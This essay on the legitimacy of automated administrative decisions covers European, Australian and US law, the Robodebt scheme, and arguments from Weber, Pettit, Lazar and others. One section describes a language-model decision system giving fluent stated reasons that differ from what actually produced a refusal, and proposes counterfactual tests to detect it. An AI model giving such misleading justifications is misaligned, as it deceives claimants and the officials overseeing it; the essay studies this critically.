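Since 2017, Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and the law leaves the agency neither discretion nor room for judgement. A permit that an agency must issue to everyone who meets fixed conditions could qualify, but not one that it may grant or refuse at its discretion. Tax and social security have their own procedural codes. The social security code allows a fully automated decision unless there is reason for an official to handle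 the individual case. A need for discretion is arguably such a reason, but the code does not explicitly include it, so a German benefits agency would have more freedom to automate than the general rule suggests.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council accepted that an algorithm could be the sole basis for some administrative decisions, provided the agency discloses that it used one, uses no sensitive data, and does not rely on the algorithm alone when it decides an appeal. The agency must also understand the system well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The Council concluded that an agency cannot rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

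Most learned models stop changing once their developers finish training them. They do not revise their own rules while in use, so the part of the decision that people often describe as a ban on self-learning systems might not apply to them. They would still have to meet the duty of detailed explanation, which is probably the harder condition for a large neural network or a language model.

Australian judges have had to consider whether a computer-generated letter is a decision at all. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax and interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest, roughly A$335,000. An official typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The office sent out the resulting letter, which he had not read, agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, interest included. Pintarich paid that amount. When the office later refused to waive more than a small part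 of the interest, he argued that it had already done so.

The taxpayer lost in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority thought that a decision generally involves a mental process as well as an outward act, and the official had never made up his mind to waive anything. Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that people can make decisions without explicit mental engagement. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

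The ruling could hurt people because it allows an agency to disown a letter they have relied on. It could also leave applicants with nothing to appeal against, because if a decision needs a mental process, a refusal that no official thought about may not be a decision. A statute can solve this by treating the computer's output as an official's decision. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, advises that a system needs express legislative authority to make decisions under an act, and that the act should name someone as ultimately responsible, usually a minister or agency head. It treats "reasonable efforts" as a matter of judgement, on which agencies should take advice before asking for a power to automate. The note is guidance, not official policy.

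The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more than individual decisions. It classes AI as high-risk if public bodies use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. These bodies must keep logs, register their use of the system, assess its effect on fundamental rights, have competent people oversee it, and explain its role to affected people who ask. Ordinary tax assessments and building permits are not on the high-risk list. Complying with the Act does not give an agency decision-making power it otherwise lacks.

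The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Many systems that public authorities already use have until 2030. Anyone assessing an EU state's legitimacy should check which dates apply before counting these duties as protection.

American federal guidance also relies on management duties. In April 2025 the White House replaced its March 2024 memorandum on AI with M-25-21, though Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, treats the earlier one as current. Federal agencies must still test high-impact AI before using it, monitor its effects, keep people overseeing it and offer a way to appeal. The new memorandum dropped the duty to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Agencies can waive some requirements, and a refused applicant cannot sue to enforce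 the memorandum. It also doesn't bind the states, which run the Medicaid and unemployment programmes where Calo and Citron found many of their worst cases.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to recover social security payments it believed it had overpaid. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why, and the government treated those who could not as debtors.

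Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system would find an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, even though she owed nothing.

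Social security law based payments on what people actually earned in each fortnight, and the averaged figure was an assumption about those earnings. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared the debts invalid where the government had relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady income. Averaging might be fair evidence about someone on a fixed salary, but many people who need benefits have casual or intermittent work. The government had also made recipients disprove debts that it should have proved.

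The government used this method to unlawfully claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their tax refunds and bank accounts.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) sets out the scheme's history, drawing on the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing that noted the department's advice that the law would have to change. By early March, officials had prepared a cabinet proposal in which they wrongly claimed that no new legislation was needed. They also left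 out averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The commission found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a verdict that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. A tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government kept the scheme going until late 2019. The commission also found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal advice had apparently reversed. He rejected the findings against him.

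The government promised to cancel the debts and refund what it had taken, and in 2021 it agreed to pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs. The judge who approved that settlement saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used them to challenge the settlement, alleging misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers.

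The government settled again, for up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Many claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or have their losses assessed individually. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death. The judge thought the misfeasance case was strong, especially from 2017 onwards, but no court has ruled on it because the government settled.

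The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. If the total was calculated that way, nearly three-quarters of it is money that nobody owed the government.

None of this required sophisticated technology. The central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper and an official could have explained in two sentences. The AI Act probably wouldn't cover such a system, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A more transparent or more accurate computer would not have helped, since the computer did what its designers intended. Their method was unlawful, and the people who could have stopped it ignored or concealed advice to that effect.

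The department had made a similar mistake using individual payslips. This method, called income apportionment, also attributed earnings to fortnights when people had not worked, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025). The ombudsman later found it unlawful too. Michigan's unemployment agency used a version of averaging in its MiDAS system, through which it accused at least 34,000 people of fraud within two years, according to Calo and Citron. The agency later reviewed its fraud cases and reversed 64% of them.

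Automation still made Robodebt much worse. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission regarded the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm. A caseworker reading a seasonal worker's file might have noticed that the average made no sense, and even one who missed this could not have sent out hundreds of thousands of demands. In a similar European case, the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authorities wrongly reclaimed money from thousands of parents.

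### Repairing the procedure

Abiri's proposals are meant to prevent such failures, although he considers only perceived legitimacy. He distinguishes the outward forms of law, such as published and stable rules, from the deeper claim that a political community wrote the rules and can change them. The forms alone can raise perceived legitimacy somewhat. In a survey in China that he cites, legality did so even for online censorship, though less than signs of fair treatment did. An agency could therefore gain acceptance by publishing rules that it doesn't follow, which Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing".

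Abiri recommends three repairs. A body that people already recognise as a lawmaker, such as a parliament or an agency with rule-making powers, should adopt the rules for important AI systems and give its reasons. The agency should publish a plain-language rulebook and a record of changes to it. People should be able to have decisions reviewed impartially, within a short, published time limit, by reviewers with access to the system's records. He also wants a public register that shows how appeals have changed decisions and rules.

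The register might have done the most good in Australia. People could already appeal against a Robodebt, and some won, but the government treated each defeat as applying only to that person. A public register would have shown the same method failing repeatedly. A plain-language rulebook would have helped too, because any welfare lawyer could have compared income averaging with the fortnightly test in the statute.

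Parliament could also have changed the statute to allow averaging. The debts would then have been lawful, but the woman in the example would still have received a bill for A$2,600 because she had worked for half the year. In Beetham's terms, the state would have had a legitimacy deficit rather than being illegitimate, because it would have followed the law but few people would have thought the law justified. Legitimacy requires a legal basis, but an assessor who finds one still has to examine what the law allows the system to do.

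The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address the points where the scheme should have been stopped. It recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, that ministers see any legal advice on that question, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions that reach significant legal conclusions. For automated decisions, it recommended a consistent legal framework, a clear path to review, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

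Australia still had no such framework in September 2026, when Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create one. According to a page on her website, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still developing and consulting on its own safeguards.

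## Whether government by AI is still government by rules

A statute can authorise software to decide claims, but that does not show that the software applies the statute's conditions, or any stable conditions. This matters because rational-legal authority rests on obedience to enacted rules, not to anyone's personal wishes. Supporters of automation can find encouragement in Weber. In the chapter on bureaucracy reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, he writes that a fully developed bureaucracy compares with other organisations as machine production does with production by hand. It is faster, more precise and cheaper, and it depends above all on "calculable rules". He adds that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", that is, the less officials' feelings affect their work. Software has no feelings, so it might complete his model.

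Weber described a judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and drops a verdict out at the bottom, with reasons read mechanically from the legal code. Critics angrily rejected this picture, and he thought this was perhaps because a consistently bureaucratic justice would come close to it. He noted that legislators sometimes require judges to treat cases individually, and that administrators claimed even more freedom. But he insisted that "rationally debatable 'reasons'" stand behind every bureaucratic act, because the official either applies a norm or weighs ends and means. Software could be quicker and more impersonal than any clerk and still make decisions without such reasons behind them.

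### The argument for rule by automation

Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that replacing officials' discretion with an automated process makes people freer and more equal. The term "rule by automation" overlaps with "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, which the philosopher John Danaher discusses in a talk on the website of the think tank IEET.

Sparks and Jayaram start from Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never does so. A slave with a kind master is still at the master's mercy. Laws help because they restrict what the powerful may do, but an official still has to decide whether a vague term covers the case, and to that extent the citizen depends on the official's will again. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a law that lets police search anyone on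 "reasonable suspicion", which leaves people dependent on what the officer finds suspicious.

Pettit accepts such discretion under certain conditions, including that people can contest decisions and have good grounds for trusting the officials, and that the law rests on equal political influence. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a person searched under those conditions is still subject to the officer's will, and that trust is hard to secure in practice. Pettit could respond that discretion is unavoidable, but Sparks and Jayaram think software has made much of it avoidable, since a program has no will to impose, gives the same answer to the same facts, and doesn't have to be flattered.

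Sparks and Jayaram make a similar argument about equality. An official who twists the rules claims a higher rank than the people she governs, whereas a program has no ends of its own to serve. The philosopher Niko Kolodny sees an advantage in laws inherited from earlier generations, because the dead cannot be anyone's social superiors, and Sparks and Jayaram argue that computers cannot be either.

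Sparks and Jayaram accept the objection that software can carry out the will of whoever commissioned it, but point out that laws can too. They still think it is better to live under criteria laid down in advance than under a fresh judgement in every case, because people can plan their lives around the criteria. For the software to serve the public rather than its designers, elected representatives or their delegates must adopt it, people must be able to contest its decisions, and it must use only factors that everyone can accept.

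They are also somewhat uneasy about their conclusion. People can criticise a program, but it makes little sense to blame or resent one, and a democratic community may need officials who can feel the public's blame.

The argument is too broad. It is meant to cover every technology, from simple rules to complicated calculations, but its strongest point is about criteria that someone set in advance, and some kinds of AI have no such criteria.

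### One rule in three kinds of software

British benefits law shows the difficulty. Britain assesses couples jointly, so a partner's income can reduce or end a claim. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit: further information for couples* (2023) tells claimants that two people who share a household count as a couple if they are married, in a civil partnership or "living together as if they were married".

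The legislation does not define that last category. The guidance for officials, *Universal Credit – Living together as a married couple*, requires them to judge the whole relationship, including money, children, stability and mutual love. No single factor is decisive, and the judgement involves more than "the cold, observable facts". In one example, Louise moves in with Andy, a disabled family friend, as his paid carer. She cooks for him, but they keep their finances separate and do not socialise together. They share a household but are not a couple. For tax credits, HMRC's *Considerations when deciding if two people should be treated as a couple* gives officials six "signposts", whose weight varies by relationship.

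Suppose the invented benefits agency has a similar rule. It refused the man's claim because it decided that he and his former girlfriend live as a couple, and her wages put them over the income limit. They separated two years ago but still share a flat because neither can afford to move out.

To apply the rule with a rule-based system, the agency has to turn it into conditions. It might define a couple as two adults who have shared an address for six months and have a joint tenancy, a joint bank account or a child together. The man has a joint tenancy with his former girlfriend, so the system refuses him. He may think the condition is stupid, but he can look it up, see that it caused the refusal and try to get his name off the lease. Anyone else with the same facts gets the same answer. This is roughly what Sparks and Jayaram promise.

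The checklist leaves out most of what the guidance tells officials to consider. It would count Louise and Andy as a couple if she signed a joint lease and stayed for six months. It also moves discretion from caseworkers to whoever wrote the checklist, just as the designers of the Dutch student finance system exercised discretion when they interpreted the provisions on travel expenses. If parliament enacts the checklist, Weber's concept of legal authority still applies almost unchanged. But if the agency's IT department chooses it and nobody else reviews it, claimants are governed by the IT department.

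The agency might instead train a model on 200,000 past decisions to give each pair of people a score from 0 to 1, and treat those above 0.5 as a couple. The model would apply a standard that nobody enacted, a pattern in the data that may be too complicated for anyone to state. It might involve the length of time at an address, a gap in age and a shared phone contract. The published rule would still refer to living as a couple, and the scores might follow it quite well, but they might also reflect the prejudices of the caseworkers who made the original decisions.

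An update can then change the standard without any change in the law. The man might score 0.53 and lose his claim, then score 0.48 and be classed as single after the agency retrains the model on newer cases, even though nothing in his life has changed.

Such changes could affect many people even if the model's accuracy did not fall. Suppose 100,000 of the agency's claims depend on this rule, and the old and new models each agree with experienced caseworkers on 95% of them. Each model is then wrong about 5,000 claims. If the models have no errors in common, they disagree on 10,000 claims, although the agency could truthfully report that accuracy had not changed.

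Denmark uses a real model of a related kind to look for benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines fraud control at Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays many of the country's benefits, which was reportedly using about 60 algorithms for this purpose by 2019. One of them, Really Single, predicts people's relationship status. Its inputs include "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns, and Amnesty International complains that it is unclear what these are. The Danish authorities dispute some of the report's findings. The algorithms select people for investigation, which is a smaller power than refusing a claim, but claimants can hardly avoid an atypical living pattern if they don't know what the authority considers typical.

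On Pettit's definition, a learned model probably frees people from officials' wills, but that is not enough for government by rules. An agency that tossed a coin to decide who lived as a couple would also subject nobody to a caseworker's whims, and it would not be governing by rules. Sparks and Jayaram's own account of equality requires more. They rely on the legal theorist Paul Gowder, who requires officials to act under reasonably specific rules that already exist, to publish those rules and explain how they apply, and to draw no irrelevant distinctions between people. An opaque model can meet Pettit's definition without meeting these requirements.

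With a language-model agent, the agency can use written rules again. It could give the agent the British guidance, including the part about mutual love, along with the man's file. The agent would then have the same written instructions as officials, and anyone could read them. But the agent learns in training how to interpret the text, including how much a shared kitchen counts against separate bank accounts. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) sees the same problem with the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude model. He calls its publication a positive step, but says that how the model applied the text was still opaque.

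Caseworkers also learn from training, colleagues and tribunal decisions how to interpret rules, so learned interpretation is compatible with government by rules. The bigger worry is that a supplier's new version of the AI could change the interpretation of "lives as a couple" in every case overnight, without anyone at the agency choosing the change. Staff turnover changes interpretation more gradually, because caseworkers retire one at a time.

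Agents also weaken two of Sparks and Jayaram's assumptions. An agent that reads letters might respond better to a well-phrased account of a shared flat than to a clumsy one, which would give claimants a reason to flatter it after all. The agency could test for this by rewording the same facts and seeing whether the outcome changes. Sparks and Jayaram also set aside AI with something equivalent to a will as remote from their concerns. Whether or not today's agents have one, they can pursue a goal through many steps, so the exception is harder to ignore than it was in 2022.

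### Rationalisation and its limits

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, think people exaggerate how new the problems of government by AI are. They see AI as the latest stage of what Weber called rationalisation, in which calculation and efficiency replace tradition, emotion and personal rule. On this view, complaints that AI is cold and standardises everyone are old complaints about bureaucracy. Better engineering will not resolve them, because they apply even when a system works as its designers intended.

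Mökander and Schroeder distinguish between automating routine decisions and optimising the policy behind them. To explore the second, they imagine a country that has agreed to reduce economic inequality. Its policymakers write the goal as a formula, using measures such as the Gini index of income inequality. They choose which taxes, rates, exemptions and credits an AI system may alter, and give it detailed data on people's incomes, wealth and behaviour. The system then learns by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, as it tries a policy, observes how people respond and revises it. Zheng and colleagues tested a more modest version in a simulation, in which an AI system found tax policies that produced higher social welfare than standard ones.

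Mökander and Schroeder do not recommend this system, and they find several limits to it. A system told to maximise equality would neglect freedom and other values unless someone wrote them in. It would use taxpayers as experimental subjects and override their sense that taxes are something they owe one another. It could also learn to change what people want, and so shape the goals that voters were supposed to choose. They do see a democratic benefit in that the government would have to state its goal precisely enough for the public to argue about it.

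The tax case seems to me to break with legal authority more than they allow.

 

Weber's officials follow general rules that are "more or less stable" and that people can learn, but a self-adjusting tax keeps its goal fixed while its rate changes. A woman who takes a second job in January at a tax rate of 20% might be paying 24% by March, because the system now predicts that people like her will keep working anyway. Tax experiments also tend to work best when similar people pay different rates, which conflicts with treating like cases alike. A defender could reply that Weber accepted weighing ends and means as a reason for an official act. Even so, the woman could debate only the goal, and she would have had no reliable rule to consult before she took the job.

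Mökander and Schroeder agree with Sparks and Jayaram that automating routine decisions deserves support for the same reasons as the rule of law. But they caution that chance and officials' discretion have always softened the effect of laws, and that people may dislike a law once the state enforces it perfectly. The couple rule is a likely example. Many former partners and on-off couples probably escape it now because nobody has looked at their living arrangements. If software checked every shared address, voters might find that they never wanted the rule enforced so thoroughly, and parliament might have to rewrite it.

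### What the public needs to know

Whichever kind of software an agency uses, people outside the agency need a way to find out whether it follows the rules. Lazar bases a theory of legitimacy on this need. He argues that power over others is in tension with freedom, equality and collective self-government unless its holders have good answers to three questions that Stone and Mittelstadt also ask: who exercises the power, how, and for what ends. He adds that the public must be able to check those answers.

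Lazar gives the example of a town that appoints 100 litter constables through a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of it. The next day, a constable orders you to pick up some litter. She was selected, but she can't prove it, and Lazar doubts that her order gives you any reason to obey. He concludes that people who govern through software must be able to explain its decisions, because otherwise nobody can check their authority.

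Lazar thinks they owe this explanation mainly to the political community. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) overstates this when it summarises his view as having nothing to do with individuals understanding their own outcomes, since he includes those individuals among the people who deserve an explanation. The agency need not explain every decision unprompted, but it must be able to do so in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow.

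Lazar wants to know which rules the system applied and how its designers adapted them, what data it learned from, and whether it relied on features relevant to the decision. The agency should also be able to show whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and which people authorised, built and ran the system. Lazar doesn't ask for the mathematics of the model.

Some critics would rather have accuracy than explanations, just as a patient might prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that trials can show whether a drug works, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. The comparison fits the couple rule badly because no later event reveals whether two people lived as a couple, so "accuracy" mostly means agreement with other officials' judgements. An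 agency trying to save money may also have different interests from the claimant's.

Others worry that people will game a system they understand. If couples knew that a shared phone contract raised their score, some would cancel it. Lazar suggests that agencies could explain such systems confidentially to elected representatives. That would help parliament supervise the agency, but the refused man would still have no explanation to use in an appeal. Weber observed that bureaucracies hide their knowledge from criticism as far as they can, so an agency's claim that it needs secrecy deserves some suspicion. The claim is more plausible when the agency is choosing whom to investigate than when it is refusing someone support.

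### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Lazar also considers the objection, which he associates with John Zerilli, Jon Kleinberg and their co-authors, that human officials are opaque too. A caseworker may believe she refused the man because of his joint tenancy when the real reason was that she disliked him. If people's explanations are often rationalisations, it seems unfair to demand better ones from software.

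Lazar thinks this view is too pessimistic about human reasoning, and that an institution can explain a decision without knowing what its officials were thinking. It can show what procedure they followed, what evidence and reasons they gave, whether they treated like cases alike and who authorised them to decide. A tribunal can check most of this from the files. He believes agencies that use algorithms could meet the same demands if they chose to.

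Supporters of AI can argue that it could be easier to examine than the officials it replaces, partly because software can keep a fuller record than a clerk does. The UAE's "control tower", for example, is supposed to log what its government's AI agents do. An agency can also rerun a case with one fact changed, which is impossible with a caseworker who remembers the file. Lazar recommends such tests for detecting discrimination, but he warns that a model can infer race from other data, so changing only the recorded race may reveal little.

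But a log of an agent's steps may show which records it opened and what it wrote without showing which facts settled the outcome. The refusal letter may not show this either, because a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any decision without describing what produced it. The man's letter might state that he shares a home, bills and meals with his former girlfriend. Even if all of that is true and relevant, the model might have refused him because of a pattern it had learned about their ages or postcode.

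Courts often require only that an official's stated reasons be lawful and sufficient, but it also matters whether they are the real reasons, because a reason should govern the next case too. If shared bills and meals really led to the refusal, other people in the same position can expect the same answer, and the man can expect a different one if his arrangements change. If something else caused the refusal, no one can rely on those expectations, and the letter describes a rule that the agency isn't applying. Caseworkers can give false reasons too, but a single model can give them in far more cases.

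A satisfactory explanation would therefore tell the man which condition in the law he failed to meet and which facts the agency relied on. The agency would also need evidence that those facts decided the case. It could take 1,000 refusals that cite shared bills, change each file so that the two people pay their bills separately, and run the cases again. If 900 become approvals, the bills clearly mattered. If only 100 do, the result is ambiguous, because other facts cited in the letters may have been enough for a refusal. The agency should then change all the cited facts together. If most of the claims still fail, the cited facts were not the real reasons. The agency should also change details that ought to make no difference, such as a surname, and check that the outcomes stay the same.

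These tests are only possible if the agency keeps the version of the model that made the decision, along with its instructions and the documents it read. An agency that rents its model from a supplier should require this in the contract, because the man's appeal may take months and the supplier could replace the model in that time.

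## Whether officials still answer for decisions and correct mistakes

Keeping the old version of the model helps the refused man only if somebody at the agency will rerun his case, admit the error and pay him. If a human caseworker handled his case, he can ask her why she thinks he and his former girlfriend still live as a couple. He can try to change her mind by showing her that they have separate bank accounts and kitchen shelves, or complain to her manager, who can discipline her if she ignored his evidence. Nobody can discipline an AI system, though it can answer his question and may even reverse the refusal.

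Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that bureaucracy depends on officials who have something to lose. They draw on the "public service bargain" described by the political scientists Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge, in which officials accept narrow duties and set aside their own convictions in return for secure jobs and little blame for decisions that follow the rules. The state can hold officials to the bargain because they care about their pay, rank and, in serious cases, staying out of prison. Developers can build software that responds to rewards and penalties, but they can also switch off that response or delete the system's record of the penalty.

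The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders suggested in 2004 that people could censure misbehaving software by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson compare this to swatting a fly, which nobody would call holding the fly responsible.

A state that automates its decisions still needs people it can punish. Engineers can repair a program without punishing anyone, but someone has to look for the fault first, and the agency's staff may not mind a fault that saves it money. The people held responsible will mostly be those who choose, test and run the system, since the clerks who used to handle the files have gone.

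### Lost responsibility as a design choice

Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people assign it to something that can't be responsible. At the benefits agency, the refusal letter might say that the system assessed the claim. The caseworker would tell the man that she can't override it, the IT department would refer him to the supplier, and the supplier would say that the agency chose the settings.

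They deny that AI makes this inevitable. In their view, an ethics sink results from decisions about the software and the organisation around it, such as buying a system that keeps no usable records. They add that believing AI is unaccountable can make it so, because officials who expect every system to be opaque won't insist on a transparent one.

The framework has three requirements. First, every decision that AI affects needs a clear line of responsibility to a person, and from that person to elected politicians. Second, staff must be able to verify that the system works correctly. Third, an agency should introduce AI only where it harms neither legitimacy nor stewardship. Legitimacy here means faithfully carrying out the legislature's will, and stewardship means preserving the state's long-term ability to serve the public.

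The person who answers for a decision must have both the freedom to decide differently and something to lose if the decision is wrong. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

Officials can check an AI system's output without understanding the mathematics behind it. Schmitz and Bryson give the example of a tool that highlights where two documents disagree. Even if nobody knows how it finds the disagreements, an official can read both documents and see whether it is right. They conclude that such checking is always feasible as long as laws and decisions remain readable to people.

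Checking AI decisions properly may be feasible but too expensive. An official can check an income limit in a minute, but checking whether two people live as a couple takes about as long as deciding the claim from scratch. If the agency checks such decisions properly, it saves nothing by using AI, so it has a strong reason not to check them properly. Schmitz and Bryson are probably right that lost responsibility is a choice, but for rules of this kind, that choice costs the agency less than proper checking.

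### Discretion and differences between officials

The stewardship requirement rests partly on studies of front-line officials. Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that nobody can write instructions for every case, so officials have to interpret the ones they get. AI weakens that argument somewhat, because a language model can also interpret vague instructions.

Bernardo Zacka argues, according to Schmitz and Bryson, that officials' different moral dispositions correct and complement one another. A strict official notices fraud that her colleagues miss, a more sympathetic one notices that a rule is making people homeless, and one of them may refuse an improper instruction or go to the press. This argument is harder to answer with better software. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh worries that AI would replace this mixture with a single disposition, which she thinks most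 resembles that of the indifferent official, one of the types Zacka describes.

Schmitz and Bryson suspect that even "indifferent" may be an optimistic description, since a system could favour the company that supplies it. They also object to picturing AI as a crowd of identical officials, because there are no separate officials to count. They care about whether enough people remain, with enough independence and variety, to cope with a crisis and remember how the work is done.

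Claimants have less reason to value variety among officials. A claimant assigned to a strict official would probably prefer a consistent rule, especially if officials differ as widely as the American disability judges did. Zacka's point is more persuasive about the institution than about the single case. An agency could decide similar cases the same way and still employ people of different outlooks to review the standard, provided that managers listened to their objections. Schmitz and Bryson see another reason to keep such people, which is that an administration that carries out new orders instantly would also do so for an extreme government.

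### What twenty reviewers can check

Suppose the benefits agency employs twenty reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year. Together they have 32,000 hours, or 24 minutes for each of the 80,000 drafts. That is enough time for a reviewer to read the file in most cases and perhaps telephone the claimant.

A minister might then promise that a person will approve every decision. If the same twenty people also had to sign the 900,000 small claims, they would have 980,000 claims to get through and under two minutes for each. The agency would need 245 reviewers to give each claim 24 minutes again. Without them, the twenty reviewers would sign every claim but review the larger ones much less well than before.

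To review a draft properly, an official needs information and the power to change the result, as well as time. The number of drafts that reviewers change doesn't show whether they are checking them, since a low number could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them. The agency could find out by slipping 200 deliberately faulty drafts in among the real ones. If the reviewers caught 180, that would show they were checking what they signed, but if they caught only 20, the AI would in effect be deciding those claims as well.

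Appeals catch fewer mistakes than their prominence in law suggests. Suppose the AI decides 900,000 claims and refuses 90,000 of them, 9,000 wrongly. If one in ten wrongly refused people appeals, and every such appeal succeeds, appeals correct 900 errors and leave 8,100 in place. The agency could truthfully announce that appeals had overturned only 0.1% of the AI's decisions, although the real error rate was 1%.

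The people who stay silent may also be the ones who most need the money. *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* (Ranchordas, 2024) describes how government counters have closed and paper forms have moved online, leaving many people to deal with digital bureaucracy without help. Someone who has never seen the procedure at work may not realise she can contest a decision.

The agency would learn more about its error rate from a random check than from appeals. Reviewing 1,000 of the refusals at 24 minutes each would take 400 hours, a quarter of one reviewer's year. The reviewers would find about 100 wrong refusals, and the agency could then estimate that it had wrongly refused between 7,000 and 11,000 people. AI makes these mistakes easier to correct because a model's mistakes often share one cause, while caseworkers' mistakes tend to have many. The agency can search for similar cases and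 correct them together, but it has to choose to do so. During Robodebt, the Australian government instead treated each defeat as an isolated case.

### How officials use a machine's advice

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the computer. Researchers in aviation and healthcare have repeatedly found "automation bias", a tendency to follow an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether this bias also occurs in government, using three survey experiments in the Netherlands.

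In three experiments, participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, the second, with 904 participants, or the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

In the second experiment, however, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence". It would make human review worst where people need it most, because reviewers would question the system's doubtful results about some groups and accept those about others.

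The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this was because the civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it.

These results are less reassuring than they first appear. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so they cannot rule out that people defer too much to both. Participants also judged a hypothetical case in a survey, with no queue of several hundred more cases waiting. An official who has two minutes per file, or who is reading a fluent draft from a language model, might behave quite differently. Such a draft gives her more to agree with than a bare prediction does.

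### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The scandal that preceded the third experiment is the best-documented case of officials, courts and politicians all failing to correct the same mistakes. In 2005 the Netherlands introduced a benefit that covered part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax authority paid it in advance, based on parents' own estimates, and calculated the final amount later.

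Parents had to pay the remaining share themselves and be able to prove it. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, explains that the statute made parents liable for the whole of any sum to be recovered, which the tax authority interpreted as requiring all-or-nothing recovery. A mother who had received €15,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her share could therefore owe the full €15,000. The authority could reclaim payments from the previous five years, and some families had received about €30,000 a year.

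The government was warned more than once. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is the highest court for most administrative cases, had cautioned against passing the law without a hardship clause. Parliament added one, but it was impractical. In 2009 the government's lawyer recommended reducing the benefit where parents had not paid their share and then assessing each case individually, but the authority kept to its strict reading of the law. In 2013 it emerged that a criminal gang had been bringing people into the country to claim housing and healthcare benefits, and politicians demanded a crackdown on fraud.

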